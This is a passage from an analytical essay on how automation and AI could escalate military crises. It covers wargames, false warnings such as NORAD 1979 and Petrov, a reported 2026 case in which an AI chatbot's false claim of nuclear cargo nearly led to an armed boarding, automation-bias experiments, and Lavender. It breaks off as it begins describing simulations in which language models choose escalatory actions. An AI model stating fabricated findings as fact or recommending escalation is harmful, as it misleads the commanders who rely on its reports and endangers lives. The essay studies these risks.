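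Drones can lower the factor because nobody dies when one is lost. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump approved strikes in return, then called them off, saying that an estimated 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But because shooting down a drone kills nobody, commanders may be readier to do it, and they may misjudge how much the owner minds. Armed drones that choose their own targets differ because they can also attack first. The United States is organising for more of them. Keating (2026) reports in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that around the end of September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to oversee drones and AI.

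The case for leaving people out of the decision is strongest in cyber defence, because an attack can spread through a network before anyone reads the warning. Fukuda thinks automation is unavoidable there. The risk depends largely on where the response takes place. Software that cuts off an infected computer on its own network gives the attacker little to retaliate against. If it breaks into the attacker's computers instead, the attacker may see this as the start of a new attack, and the response may damage machines the attacker had taken over in a hospital or a third country.

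### The "flash war" argument

Some analysts fear that automated forces could fight each other faster than anyone can follow. In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, compares this to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index fell by nearly 9 per cent within minutes and recovered in less than an hour.

According to the two US regulators that investigated the crash, a large fund had started a program that sold futures contracts in proportion to trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In the model, this is what happens when *r* is above one, and neither the fund nor the traders had intended it. Prices steadied after the exchange's software halted trading in the contract for five seconds.

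Two forces could form a similar loop if each had set its systems to respond to the other's movements. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, notes that Chinese scholars use the term battlefield "singularity", and Americans "hyperwar", for combat too fast for humans to control. Competition could push even reluctant armed forces to hand control to automated systems, which might make a war harder to limit or end. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, think that current AI systems could already speed up escalation spirals and flood decision-makers with information.

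The analogy between a flash crash and a flash war is loose. Selling a futures contract takes milliseconds, while a destroyer needs hours to reach a new position and carries a limited number of missiles. A flash war is therefore most plausible in cyberspace or where forces are already within range of each other. But it would be harder to stop than a crash, because two enemies have no common authority that can halt both sides the way an exchange can halt trading. Nor could the deaths be reversed afterwards, as an exchange can cancel trades.

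There is also little evidence for the claim. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* objects that people repeat it more often than they test it, and doubts that leaders' sense of the risk of escalation depends much on which side is ahead in AI. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* lists reasons why governments will not hand nuclear decisions to machines: an enemy could manipulate the input, there are no data from past nuclear wars to train on, and there are laws and agreements against it. These are good reasons not to automate nuclear launch, but they apply much less to a ship's guns or a swarm of drones, where there are more data, the law is looser and a ship that responds late can be sunk. By Posen's reasoning, the use of these weapons could also start a nuclear crisis.

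### RAND's game

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a RAND wargame in which China faced the United States and its allies in a future East Asia. Both sides had many autonomous systems. China left much of its decision-making to AI but still had crews at sea. The Americans and Japanese kept people in charge of decisions and sent mostly uncrewed systems.

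In Fukuda's summary of the game, the allies held an exercise near the Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences on fully automatic, and China only watched. China's AI then sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans saw no point in this, and the blockade failed. China then switched to unrestricted submarine warfare, and an unmanned Japanese cargo ship sank. When the allies sent unmanned aircraft to hunt the submarines, China shot them down. The allies then sank a Chinese submarine and killed its crew, the first deaths in the game. China fired missiles at the allied fleet, which suffered casualties and withdrew. The game ended with the Americans considering an attack on China's aircraft carriers.

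RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. Fukuda's account, though, gives more evidence of misunderstanding than of speed. China probably thought it safe to attack unmanned ships and aircraft, but the allies disagreed, and people on the allied side decided to sink the submarine. RAND also judged escalation least likely when people make the decisions and machines are in the field, and most likely when those roles are reversed. The safer combination, however, left the allies reacting to China's moves.

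This was one exploratory game, and its players had to imagine how the machines would behave. It is useful for finding ways a crisis could go wrong, but not for estimating how often each would occur.

### The Hoover Institution's crisis games

Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution runs each of her crisis games with many groups, which lets her compare their decisions. Former heads of state, foreign ministers and senior NATO officers have played a nuclear crisis game she designed in 2018. Groups had played it 115 times when Reader Supported News published *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*. In 2023 Schneider and two colleagues reported that teams with a cyber weakness in their nuclear command were no quicker to use nuclear weapons, but the weakness encouraged them to delegate authority or automate. If real governments react the same way, fear of losing control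 in a crisis could lead them to hand some of it to subordinates or machines beforehand.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a later game that deals directly with an AI weapon. In 48 teams, 214 players from government, the armed forces, intelligence and universities advised the US president in a stand-off between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. In the first move they set rules of engagement for a new AI-enabled weapon. The organisers told some teams that the weapon was accurate and others that it was not, and likewise varied how well the crew had trained with it. In the second move the weapon misfired and killed Chinese militia members, whatever the team had recommended. China then tried either to escalate or to maintain the status quo.

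China's posture had a measurable effect on the teams' choices, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training did not. A preset response usually depends only on what the opponent has done, whereas the teams also seemed to consider what the opponent wanted. It would be reassuring if people in a real crisis did too. Restraint often did not last, however. About 65 per cent of the teams that took de-escalatory steps in the first move took aggressive ones in the second, compared with 94 per cent of those that had been aggressive from the start.

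The game used two levels each of accuracy and training, with only about twelve teams for each combination, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. The players also leaned towards an American view of the crisis. China's moves were scripted, so the game tested one side's reaction to an accident rather than a long exchange between two sides.

Keating played a version on the Chinese side in autumn 2025. The naval commander asked to switch on an AI hub that could coordinate the defences of all his ships and had been 95 per cent accurate in tests. Keating's team allowed it only if a person gave the final order to fire. Every other group made the same choice and stuck to it as the crisis got worse. This is some evidence against the idea that officials will hand over control as soon as they feel pressed, although the players were in a conference room and faced no real attack. The script had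 the hub malfunction and kill American troops anyway, so the game can't show whether requiring a person's order would have prevented the deaths.

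## How warning and intelligence procedures pass on a false report

The players in these crisis games could rely on what the organisers told them, including that a system had killed American troops. A real commander has only reports to go on, and some of them are false.

A warning of attack passes through several stages. A satellite detects heat, a computer compares it with the pattern of a missile launch, and an operator reads the result. A warning centre then calls other headquarters into a conference, and a senior officer informs the political leaders. An intelligence report moves more slowly, from a source through an analyst to the people who act on it.

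A false report is checked at a given step only if someone there looks at evidence that could prove it wrong, such as a reading from a different sensor. At many steps, an officer just shortens the report, gives it a priority and sends it on. People at the next desk take it more seriously because it now comes from a higher headquarters, although nobody has learned anything new.

### The exercise scenario of November 1979

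On 9 November 1979, data from an exercise scenario got into the live warning system at NORAD, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Screens there showed a large Soviet missile attack on the United States, as did screens at the Strategic Air Command, the Pentagon's command centre and its reserve site. NORAD first blamed an operator's mistake with a tape, but it could never reproduce the fault exactly.

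Standing procedures took effect at once. Missile crews received a preliminary warning, and about ten fighters took off from bases in the United States and Canada. The president's airborne command post also took off, without the president aboard. Meanwhile, the officers in the warning conference checked the satellites and radars directly. None had detected a launch, and after about six minutes the officers concluded there was no attack.

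The false attack appeared on screens at four command centres, but NORAD's computers fed all four, so their agreement did not confirm it. It also looked convincing because planners had written the scenario to resemble a real attack. Seven months later, a faulty computer chip sent false missile counts to some of the same headquarters. These counts kept changing and differed from screen to screen, which gave the officers an obvious reason to doubt them.

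The officers had also dealt with false alarms before. Between January 1979 and June 1980, American warning centres held more than 3,700 routine conferences about sensor readings and 147 more to consider whether an object might threaten North America.

In the 1979 false alarm, procedures prevented harm because they required officers to check the raw data before anyone could treat the warning screens as proof. The procedures also called for launching fighters, which Soviet observers might have noticed. Brezhnev complained to President Carter within days. The Air Force later built a separate site for testing warning software so that a test could no longer reach the live screens. This was probably a more useful fix than telling operators to be careful.

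### Petrov's alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker south of Moscow that received signals from Soviet early-warning satellites. The computer showed one American missile launch, then four more, and gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Tensions were high after Soviet fighters shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, killing all 269 people on board.

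Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm, and later gave several reasons. He didn't believe anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he distrusted the new satellite system. His operators could see no missile on the satellite images. Ground radar showed nothing either, but missiles would not have come within its range for several more minutes. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket exhaust.

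By Petrov's account, his instructions were to pass on what the computer showed, so his decision departed at least partly from procedure. He was an engineer who had helped write them, and he thought an ordinary duty officer might have reported an attack. Most of this comes from interviews he gave years later. His superiors reprimanded him for gaps in his logbook.

It is less clear that Petrov prevented a war. If he had reported an attack, the General Staff could still have waited for the radars, and Russia has since said that neither country would have considered launching on a warning from a single system. But the leaders would have been waiting after a senior officer had confirmed the warning, and nobody knows how much that would have raised the risk of a launch.

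His best argument, that a real attack would be massive, rested on what his training had described. If the United States had launched a small first strike on Soviet command posts, the same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a real warning.

### The Chinese ship

The false report in a recent American case came from an AI chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, broke the story for CNN on 18 September. The incident took place that spring, during the war with Iran. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, and other summaries of the CNN story give this sequence:

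1. US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, supplied intelligence about the manifest, or cargo list, of a Chinese ship in the Middle East.
2. A Special Operations Command analyst asked an AI chatbot about it.
3. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme.
4. The analyst used AI again, to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report.
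5. The report circulated in the military, and recipients treated it as ordinary intelligence.
6. The military moved to intercept the ship. Armed personnel prepared to board it, and aircraft were already in the air.
7. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, discovered the chatbot's error and called the operation off.

This account comes entirely from unnamed sources. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, four people told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship. Two mentioned the boarding party, and two mentioned the aircraft. Neither the Pentagon nor the command in Hawaii responded to CNN.

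CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* notes that CNN also could not find out whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* says there is no information on which checks the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation, or on whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong.

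Step 3 is also unclear. In most summaries the chatbot combined the public and the secret information, but in The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* the analyst gave it both. If the analyst chose the evidence, a supervisor could at least have asked why, but if the software searched for it, perhaps nobody knew what the conclusion was based on.

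Step 4 probably did the most damage. A standard format normally signals that people have done work such as comparing sources and marking the doubtful ones. Until recently, someone who could write a convincing report in that format had usually been trained to do that work. A chatbot can write such a report without doing the work. The recipients trusted the format because it had mostly been a reliable sign, so they were not especially careless.

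Nobody has said why officials took a closer look. A rule may have required them to review the evidence before boarding a foreign ship, in which case the procedure worked, though very late. Or one officer may have happened to be curious, and the United States was lucky. The claim may also have attracted attention because it was so alarming, and a less alarming false report, such as one about a cargo of drone engines, might have reached the boarding party without a second look.

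One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war", but that is hard to judge. Intelligence agencies could make this kind of mistake long before chatbots. In 1993 American officials accused another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship waited at sea for weeks while the governments argued, until Saudi and Chinese inspectors, with American advisers, searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious, but there was no fighting. In 2026, however, armed Americans were about to board without an agreement between the governments, in the middle of a war.

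One source said that such "hallucinations", false statements that a model presents as fact, had also occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. Officials complained of pressure to produce reports faster and said there is no single standard for verifying AI output. According to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, several thought younger analysts trusted the tools too readily. Experiments on automation bias are better evidence than this impression.

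Machine-written intelligence is likely to become more common. Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said the agency recently used AI to create its first autonomous intelligence report, according to OODA Loop's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze intel from human spies*.

### The arithmetic of confirmation

An obvious safeguard is to wait for a second report. How much that helps depends on where the second report comes from.

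Suppose that one in a hundred ships of a certain kind carries parts for nuclear weapons. Suppose also that analysts report 90 per cent of the ships that do and, by mistake, 5 per cent of those that don't. A report is then 18 times likelier if the claim is true (90 ÷ 5). These numbers are invented, but they make the calculation easy to follow for 10,000 ships:

| | Ships with nuclear parts | Ships without | Chance that the claim is true |
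|---|---|---|---|
| Before any report | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| After one report | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| After two independent reports | 81 | about 25 | 77% |
| After one report and a copy of it | 90 | 495 | 15% |

Innocent ships are so much more common that even a small error rate produces more false reports than true ones, so a single report against a ship is probably false even if the source is fairly good. A second, independent report rules out most of the innocent ships, because both reports would have to be wrong about the same ship. Copies of the first report rule out none, though a commander who received ten of them would probably feel very sure.

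Often nobody knows whether the second report is a copy of the first. If there is an even chance that it is, the claim is about 25 per cent likely to be true, compared with 15 per cent if the report is certainly a copy and 77 per cent if it is independent. An even chance that the report is a copy therefore removes most of its value as confirmation.

The result also depends heavily on the starting probability. If only one ship in ten thousand carries such parts, two independent reports raise the chance that this one does to about 3 per cent. Petrov in effect reasoned this way when he weighed his own low estimate of the chance of an American attack against the computer's high rating.

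A claim with a 15 per cent chance of being true still gives a commander good reason to follow the ship, photograph it and ask which port loaded it. These steps carry little risk and produce new evidence, whereas an armed boarding would produce evidence but start a crisis at the same time.

The same reasoning also shows a weakness in the NORAD rule Bruce Blair described, which let strategic intelligence count as one of the two signs needed for high confidence in an attack. Such intelligence is a reason to expect trouble, but it can hardly confirm that a particular flash on a satellite image is a missile.

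### How a summary hides a common origin

Intelligence services have long had trouble with circular reporting, in which a claim returns to its starting point by another route and looks like confirmation. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons rested mostly on one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made the laboratories up. His statements filled about a hundred reports.

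An AI summary can make such repetition harder to notice. Suppose three other headquarters had received the false report on the Chinese ship, and each had mentioned it in its own daily report. An officer at a fourth then asks a chatbot what is known about the ship. The chatbot finds four documents and answers that several commands report nuclear components on board. The answer looks accurate because each document does contain the claim, but all four are based on one analyst's query.

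A careful reader of the four original reports might have noticed the same odd phrase or misspelt ship's name in each. Rewording removes these clues to a common source. It can also remove a "possibly", so that by the third summary a guess is stated as fact.

Two reports can share an error even if neither copies the other. Two analysts working separately are likely to get the same wrong answer if they give the same manifest to the same model. The same problem arises when three staffs rely on one model, but here the shared error makes a false report seem confirmed rather than causing a deception to be missed.

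The press repeated the story about the ship in the same way. The accounts above all rely on CNN, but the story looks well confirmed because many outlets ran it. CNN's "components of a nuclear weapons program" also became "nuclear arms on board" in TechRadar's headline. CNN's reporters spoke to four people, which is far better than one, although the four may have heard parts of the story from each other. The outline is probably right, but repetition by other outlets is no reason to be more confident in it.

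Software could also help, because a program can trace thousands of reports to their sources much faster than a person can and show an officer that nine documents have a single origin. This works only if every report keeps a reference to the evidence behind it. Proposed rules for labelling AI output would meet part of that requirement, but a label saying that a machine wrote the text doesn't identify where the claim came from.

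### Outdated data at Minab

The American strike on the school in Minab on 28 February 2026 involved an outdated record. The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. According to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, satellite images show a single compound in 2013 and, by 2016, a fence and a separate entrance for the school. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 182.

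American databases still listed the site as military. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. Several people reviewed the building over the years, but nobody updated its entry.

The targeting platform also had built-in alerts for records that needed checking. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that three people told CNN in July that commanders had set these alerts aside because they wanted to move quickly. Analysts had updated the records on mobile and more threatening targets first and had not reached all the fixed sites. If commanders did set the alerts aside, they may not have broken any rule, since US doctrine makes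 formal vetting of a target's intelligence optional. It is unclear whether Central Command, which ran the campaign, formally vetted the intelligence on this target.

AI's part is much less certain. Central Command used Maven in the campaign, and reporters initially asked whether Claude, Anthropic's language model, had picked the school. Defense One (2026) pointed out that Claude was one part of the larger Maven system. Pentagon investigators found that over-reliance on AI was among the causes, along with flawed intelligence and old imagery, according to a Bloomberg article carried by The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Staff had apparently expected Maven to detect outdated intelligence, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Palantir responded that identifying such deficiencies was not its responsibility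 and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

Former officials quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* thought the compound had probably been on a target list for years, in which case AI wasn't needed to find it. That is compatible with the investigators' reported view, because people could have listed the site long ago and others could have skipped a check in 2026, assuming the software had done it. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* concludes that the available reporting doesn't establish that an AI system decided to attack the school. It is also not known whether Maven ranked the site or displayed any warning about it. The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, when O'Connor (2026) reviewed the war in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

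An outdated record can also draw an outside country into a war. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The CIA had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases meant to catch such errors still listed the embassy at its old address.

Central Command has since made dozens of changes to Maven, its targeting software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relies on Bloomberg. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use, but it still can't correct the official database. The command also draws on more public information and has tightened its rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

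These changes do more to address the loss of the analyst's note in 2019 than the alerts that commanders reportedly set aside. A new flag is useful only if someone has the time to investigate it and the authority to delay the strike. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, whether it came from a person or a machine. Central Command's team for preventing and reviewing civilian harm was the natural group to do such checks, but officials cut it from ten people to one and later restored only a few of the posts.

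## How officers use advice from a machine

A headquarters can trust its software too little and too much in the same campaign. According to reports on the Minab strike, commanders set aside alerts about records that needed checking, while staff relied on Maven to detect outdated intelligence by itself.

Psychologists divide automation bias into two kinds of error: errors of commission, in which a person acts on a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when the evidence shows it is the better guide.

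### What moves people between the two

In a 1999 experiment by the psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues, students watched gauges on a simulated flight, some with a computer aid and some without. The aid failed to announce a few events that the gauges showed clearly. Students with the aid missed about 41 per cent of these events, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. Reluctance to use a machine's advice often begins when people see the machine make a mistake. In experiments published in 2015, people who had watched a forecasting program make errors went back to their own forecasts, even when they had seen it outperform them.

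A heavy workload makes automation bias more likely, because checking takes attention that the operator needs elsewhere. A short deadline does too, because an operator can read a label faster than the data behind it. Severe stress can have the opposite effect and make people cling to what they already believe. Mackiewicz (2026) writes in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* that pressure from the organisation also makes decisions less reliable when time is short.

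Accountability can also either reduce or encourage overreliance on a machine. In a later study by Skitka's group, students who expected to answer for their overall accuracy made fewer automation errors. But an officer has to explain why he overruled approved software, and following it gives him an excuse if he turns out to be wrong. The effect depends largely on whether superiors ask how he checked the advice or only whether he followed it.

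Reliable software also makes people less watchful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people make significantly more of these errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Suppose one aid is wrong 10 per cent of the time and its users catch half the mistakes, so 5 per cent get through. A better aid is wrong 2 per cent of the time, but its users catch only a tenth of the mistakes, so 1.8 per cent get through. The better aid is still preferable, but if an enemy learns to fool it, few of its users will notice.

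### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. One sailor reported a military identification signal, which had probably come from a fighter on the ground. Others reported that the aircraft was speeding up and descending towards the ship, although the ship's Aegis system had recorded it climbing the whole time. Captain Will Rogers fired about seven minutes after take-off. The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, later said he had judged the same aircraft to be no threat.

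According to the Navy's investigation, Aegis could show an aircraft's height, speed and course but not its type. Identifying the type was the crew's job, and they misread mostly correct data. The investigators blamed stress and an unconscious tendency to fit the evidence to an attack the crew already expected. This differs from the account by Kahn and colleagues, who treat the incident as a case of algorithm aversion in which Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected the answer.

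The equipment made the mistake easier to make. Aegis displayed height as a number on a small screen, so an operator had to compare several readings to see whether an aircraft was climbing. It had also given the airliner a new track number when it merged the two ships' radar tracks, and the old number went to another aircraft, which was descending. Some later analysts think Rogers asked about the old number and got accurate information about that other aircraft.

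The investigators recommended considering a display that would show directly whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. In 1990 the Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, which developed clearer displays and trained crews to exchange information and correct each other's errors.

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot crew made the opposite mistake and trusted a computer that was wrong. The computer had classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as an anti-radar missile flying at the battery. The aircraft's identification signal wasn't working, and the crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both airmen. British investigators found that the computer's criteria for such missiles were too broad, and that the battery lacked the communications to get a wider picture of the sky.

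According to Scharre's *Army of None*, Patriot batteries then had orders to keep their launchers on standby so that the system could not fire by itself. On 2 April, ten days after this safeguard began, a unit detected a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare them. The officer did not realise that the system, still in automatic mode, would then fire. It fired at once, and the missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

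*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, to which an established practice of leaving the system on its automatic settings contributed. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later called for more operator control, with changes to the software, displays and training. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the accidents, was still arguing in 2017 that crews of automated systems need more training than the Army gave them.

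An order to distrust the computer might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have helped the airliner. Each service had to teach its crews when to believe the computer, which is much harder than raising or lowering their overall trust in it.

### Nine thousand people and a picture of an aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn tested this kind of judgement in a survey of 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United States. The Chinese and Russian samples covered only people in cities. Each participant had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country or an adversary.

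1. Participants practised on five pictures, with no time limit, and learned after each whether they were right.
2. They then saw ten more pictures, with part of the aircraft hidden, and had seven or ten seconds for each.
3. After most answers, a "team member" gave advice. It was either an AI or a human analyst, and was described either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training.
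4. Participants could then change their answer. Whether the advice was right or wrong was random.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Those who knew least about AI were a little wary of its advice, with an estimated 20 per cent chance of switching after receiving it. That chance rose to 25 per cent among those who knew a little about AI and fell to 16 per cent among those who knew most.

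These effects are small. Calling the AI extensively tested raised switching by 1.7 percentage points, and a harder picture raised it by 3.5. Self-confidence had a somewhat larger effect. After AI advice, people who had failed every practice round switched more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for people with a perfect practice score. Together, all the traits in the model explain only about 1.5 per cent of the variation in switching.

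Switching also includes people who followed correct advice, so it isn't the same as automation bias. Participants weren't told that the advice was wrong about half the time, no better than chance. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a description of a new system, which may be quite different from how an officer treats one he has used for months.

### The West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course in international relations, and 236 completed the task. They compared these cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They tested for automation bias only on the easier pictures, where participants could see for themselves whether the AI was right.

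| | Comparable public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Trials with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of these trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice, share of these trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The last row is the most useful because it excludes the trials in which the AI was right. Its figures are also adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and knowledge of AI. The 95 per cent ranges are 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public and 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets. The cadets' advantage is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain, and the estimate for cadets is based on 20 mistakes.

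The cadets also responded, rightly, to how well the adviser had been tested. They switched 8.5 per cent of the time when it was well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not. Whether it was human made little difference. Testing made almost no difference to how often the public switched (11.7 and 11.4 per cent).

The study can't show that the academy's training explains the difference between the cadets and the public, because the public sample answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time many students had caught a chatbot making things up. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap doesn't matter, because the task hadn't changed and most people still knew little about AI. But the cadets' experience of AI probably had changed. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public leaned clearly the other way.

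The figure for ignoring correct advice is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the cadets answered 1,180 of the easier pictures, and if about 44 per cent of those came with AI advice, as was the case for all pictures, there were roughly 519 trials with advice. The table lists 516, so the count may include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. In those trials, a cadet who was already right and kept the same answer would be counted as rejecting good advice. Kahn and colleagues also concede that people may have kept their answers out of confidence rather than distrust. The figure is therefore not good evidence that officers are averse to AI nearly half the time.

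The survey probably understates how common automation bias is in a headquarters, partly because participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. A Maven user often starts from a detection that the software has already labelled, and has no answer of their own to defend. The survey also could not measure errors of omission, which Skitka's students often made.

*Black Box Warfare*, a July 2026 article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, studies human judgement with a high-fidelity replica of an AI decision aid for military targeting. A replica can reproduce features of real equipment that a picture quiz leaves out, such as the screen layout and the order in which information arrives. The article does not study decisions about whether to enlarge a war.

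### Lavender and the approval step

Rules can also make approving a target a formality, even if nobody is biased. The best-known allegation concerns Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, who said Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army had checked a sample and found the system right about 90 per cent of the time. Some officers said they spent around 20 seconds on a name before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man.

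The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether a person was a militant. It said Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues partly agree with the military. Citing a *Washington Post* article from December 2024, they think the early reports of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong. They believe the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. Outsiders can't tell who is right, because the officers were anonymous and the military had an obvious interest in denying what they said.

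Under both versions, whoever set the standard would still make a large part of the decision. If the 90 per cent figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were on it by mistake. An officer with 20 seconds can't find them, because the evidence that would clear someone takes longer to read. He may be following the procedure without particularly trusting the software.

The list was short enough to check more slowly. Spending an hour on each of the 37,000 names would have taken a hundred analysts about nine weeks, at 40 hours a week. That would have been a serious burden in wartime, but not an impossible one. If the officers' account is right, the army put speed ahead of checking.

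Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that AI moves parts of human judgement deeper into the targeting system rather than replacing it. Israel's Lavender system would be an extreme case, since by the time an officer saw a name, someone had already decided what made a person suspicious. Critics have also challenged American AI targeting, warning at a hearing in Washington on 16 September that it may move faster than people can verify it, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

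### From identifying a target to widening a war

A wrong identification doesn't necessarily escalate a conflict. The Patriots hit friendly aircraft, so no enemy had a reason to respond. Iran called the Vincennes attack deliberate, but accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq about two weeks later. Some historians think the attack helped convince Iranian leaders that the United States was about to enter the war against them. The effect depends on who is hit and how their government interprets it, and none of the surveys measured that.

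Deciding whether to widen a war also differs from the task in the surveys. The aircraft pictures had correct answers, and participants could practise until they knew how good they were. A staff deciding whether to bomb a second country's airfields has no known answer to check against, and may not learn for years, if ever, whether the advice was good. Even a staff of careful officers can go wrong if everyone assumes that somebody else has checked the software. Several people could have questioned the chatbot's report on the Chinese ship before it reached a boarding party.

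The experiments with crisis teams come closer, but they have tested other things. In early 2023, CSIS ran crisis simulations with players who had at least ten years' experience in national security. It varied how much they knew about a rival power's AI, not what an AI advised them to do. Lamparth and colleagues told their teams how accurate an AI weapon was and found no measurable effect on the teams' choices, whereas the cadets responded to a single sentence about testing. These results are compatible because the cadets, with seven seconds and a blurred picture, had little to go on except the adviser's reputation, while the crisis teams had China's behaviour to consider.

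The War College game with Donovan is still the closest thing to a test of staff advice, but only one team had the tool. A proper test would give many staffs the same crisis, with some seeing a machine's recommendation, others the same recommendation from a human planner, and the rest none. It would also have to vary what is recommended. If officers tend to follow the machine, advice to wait will calm a crisis and advice to strike will make it worse. Distrust can also have either effect, because a commander who distrusts software may ignore its advice to attack or its correct finding that an approaching aircraft is harmless.

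The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which campaigns for nuclear disarmament, worries that a commander can't ask a model why it recommended a strike. Better explanations are not a reliable remedy. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI. Designs that make users check the answer themselves have worked better. But in a decision about escalation, there may be nothing to check it against except other people's judgement.

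Trust may also spread from one task to another. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) predicts that as machines get tactical questions right more often, their recommendations will carry more weight in other areas of national security. That seems likely, but the added trust would be only partly justified. An officer who has watched a system recognise a thousand vehicles has good reason to trust it with the next one, but he has learned almost nothing about whether it can predict how Beijing would react to a blockade, even if both answers appear on the same screen.

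## What language models choose in simulated crises

Researchers study what language models would advise in a crisis by placing them in simulated ones and recording which actions they choose. The results range from almost no nuclear use to nuclear use in every game, sometimes for the same model, so a result means little without the details of the test.

### How such a test works

Much of the later work builds on *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training in which people rate a model's answers. One run worked like this:

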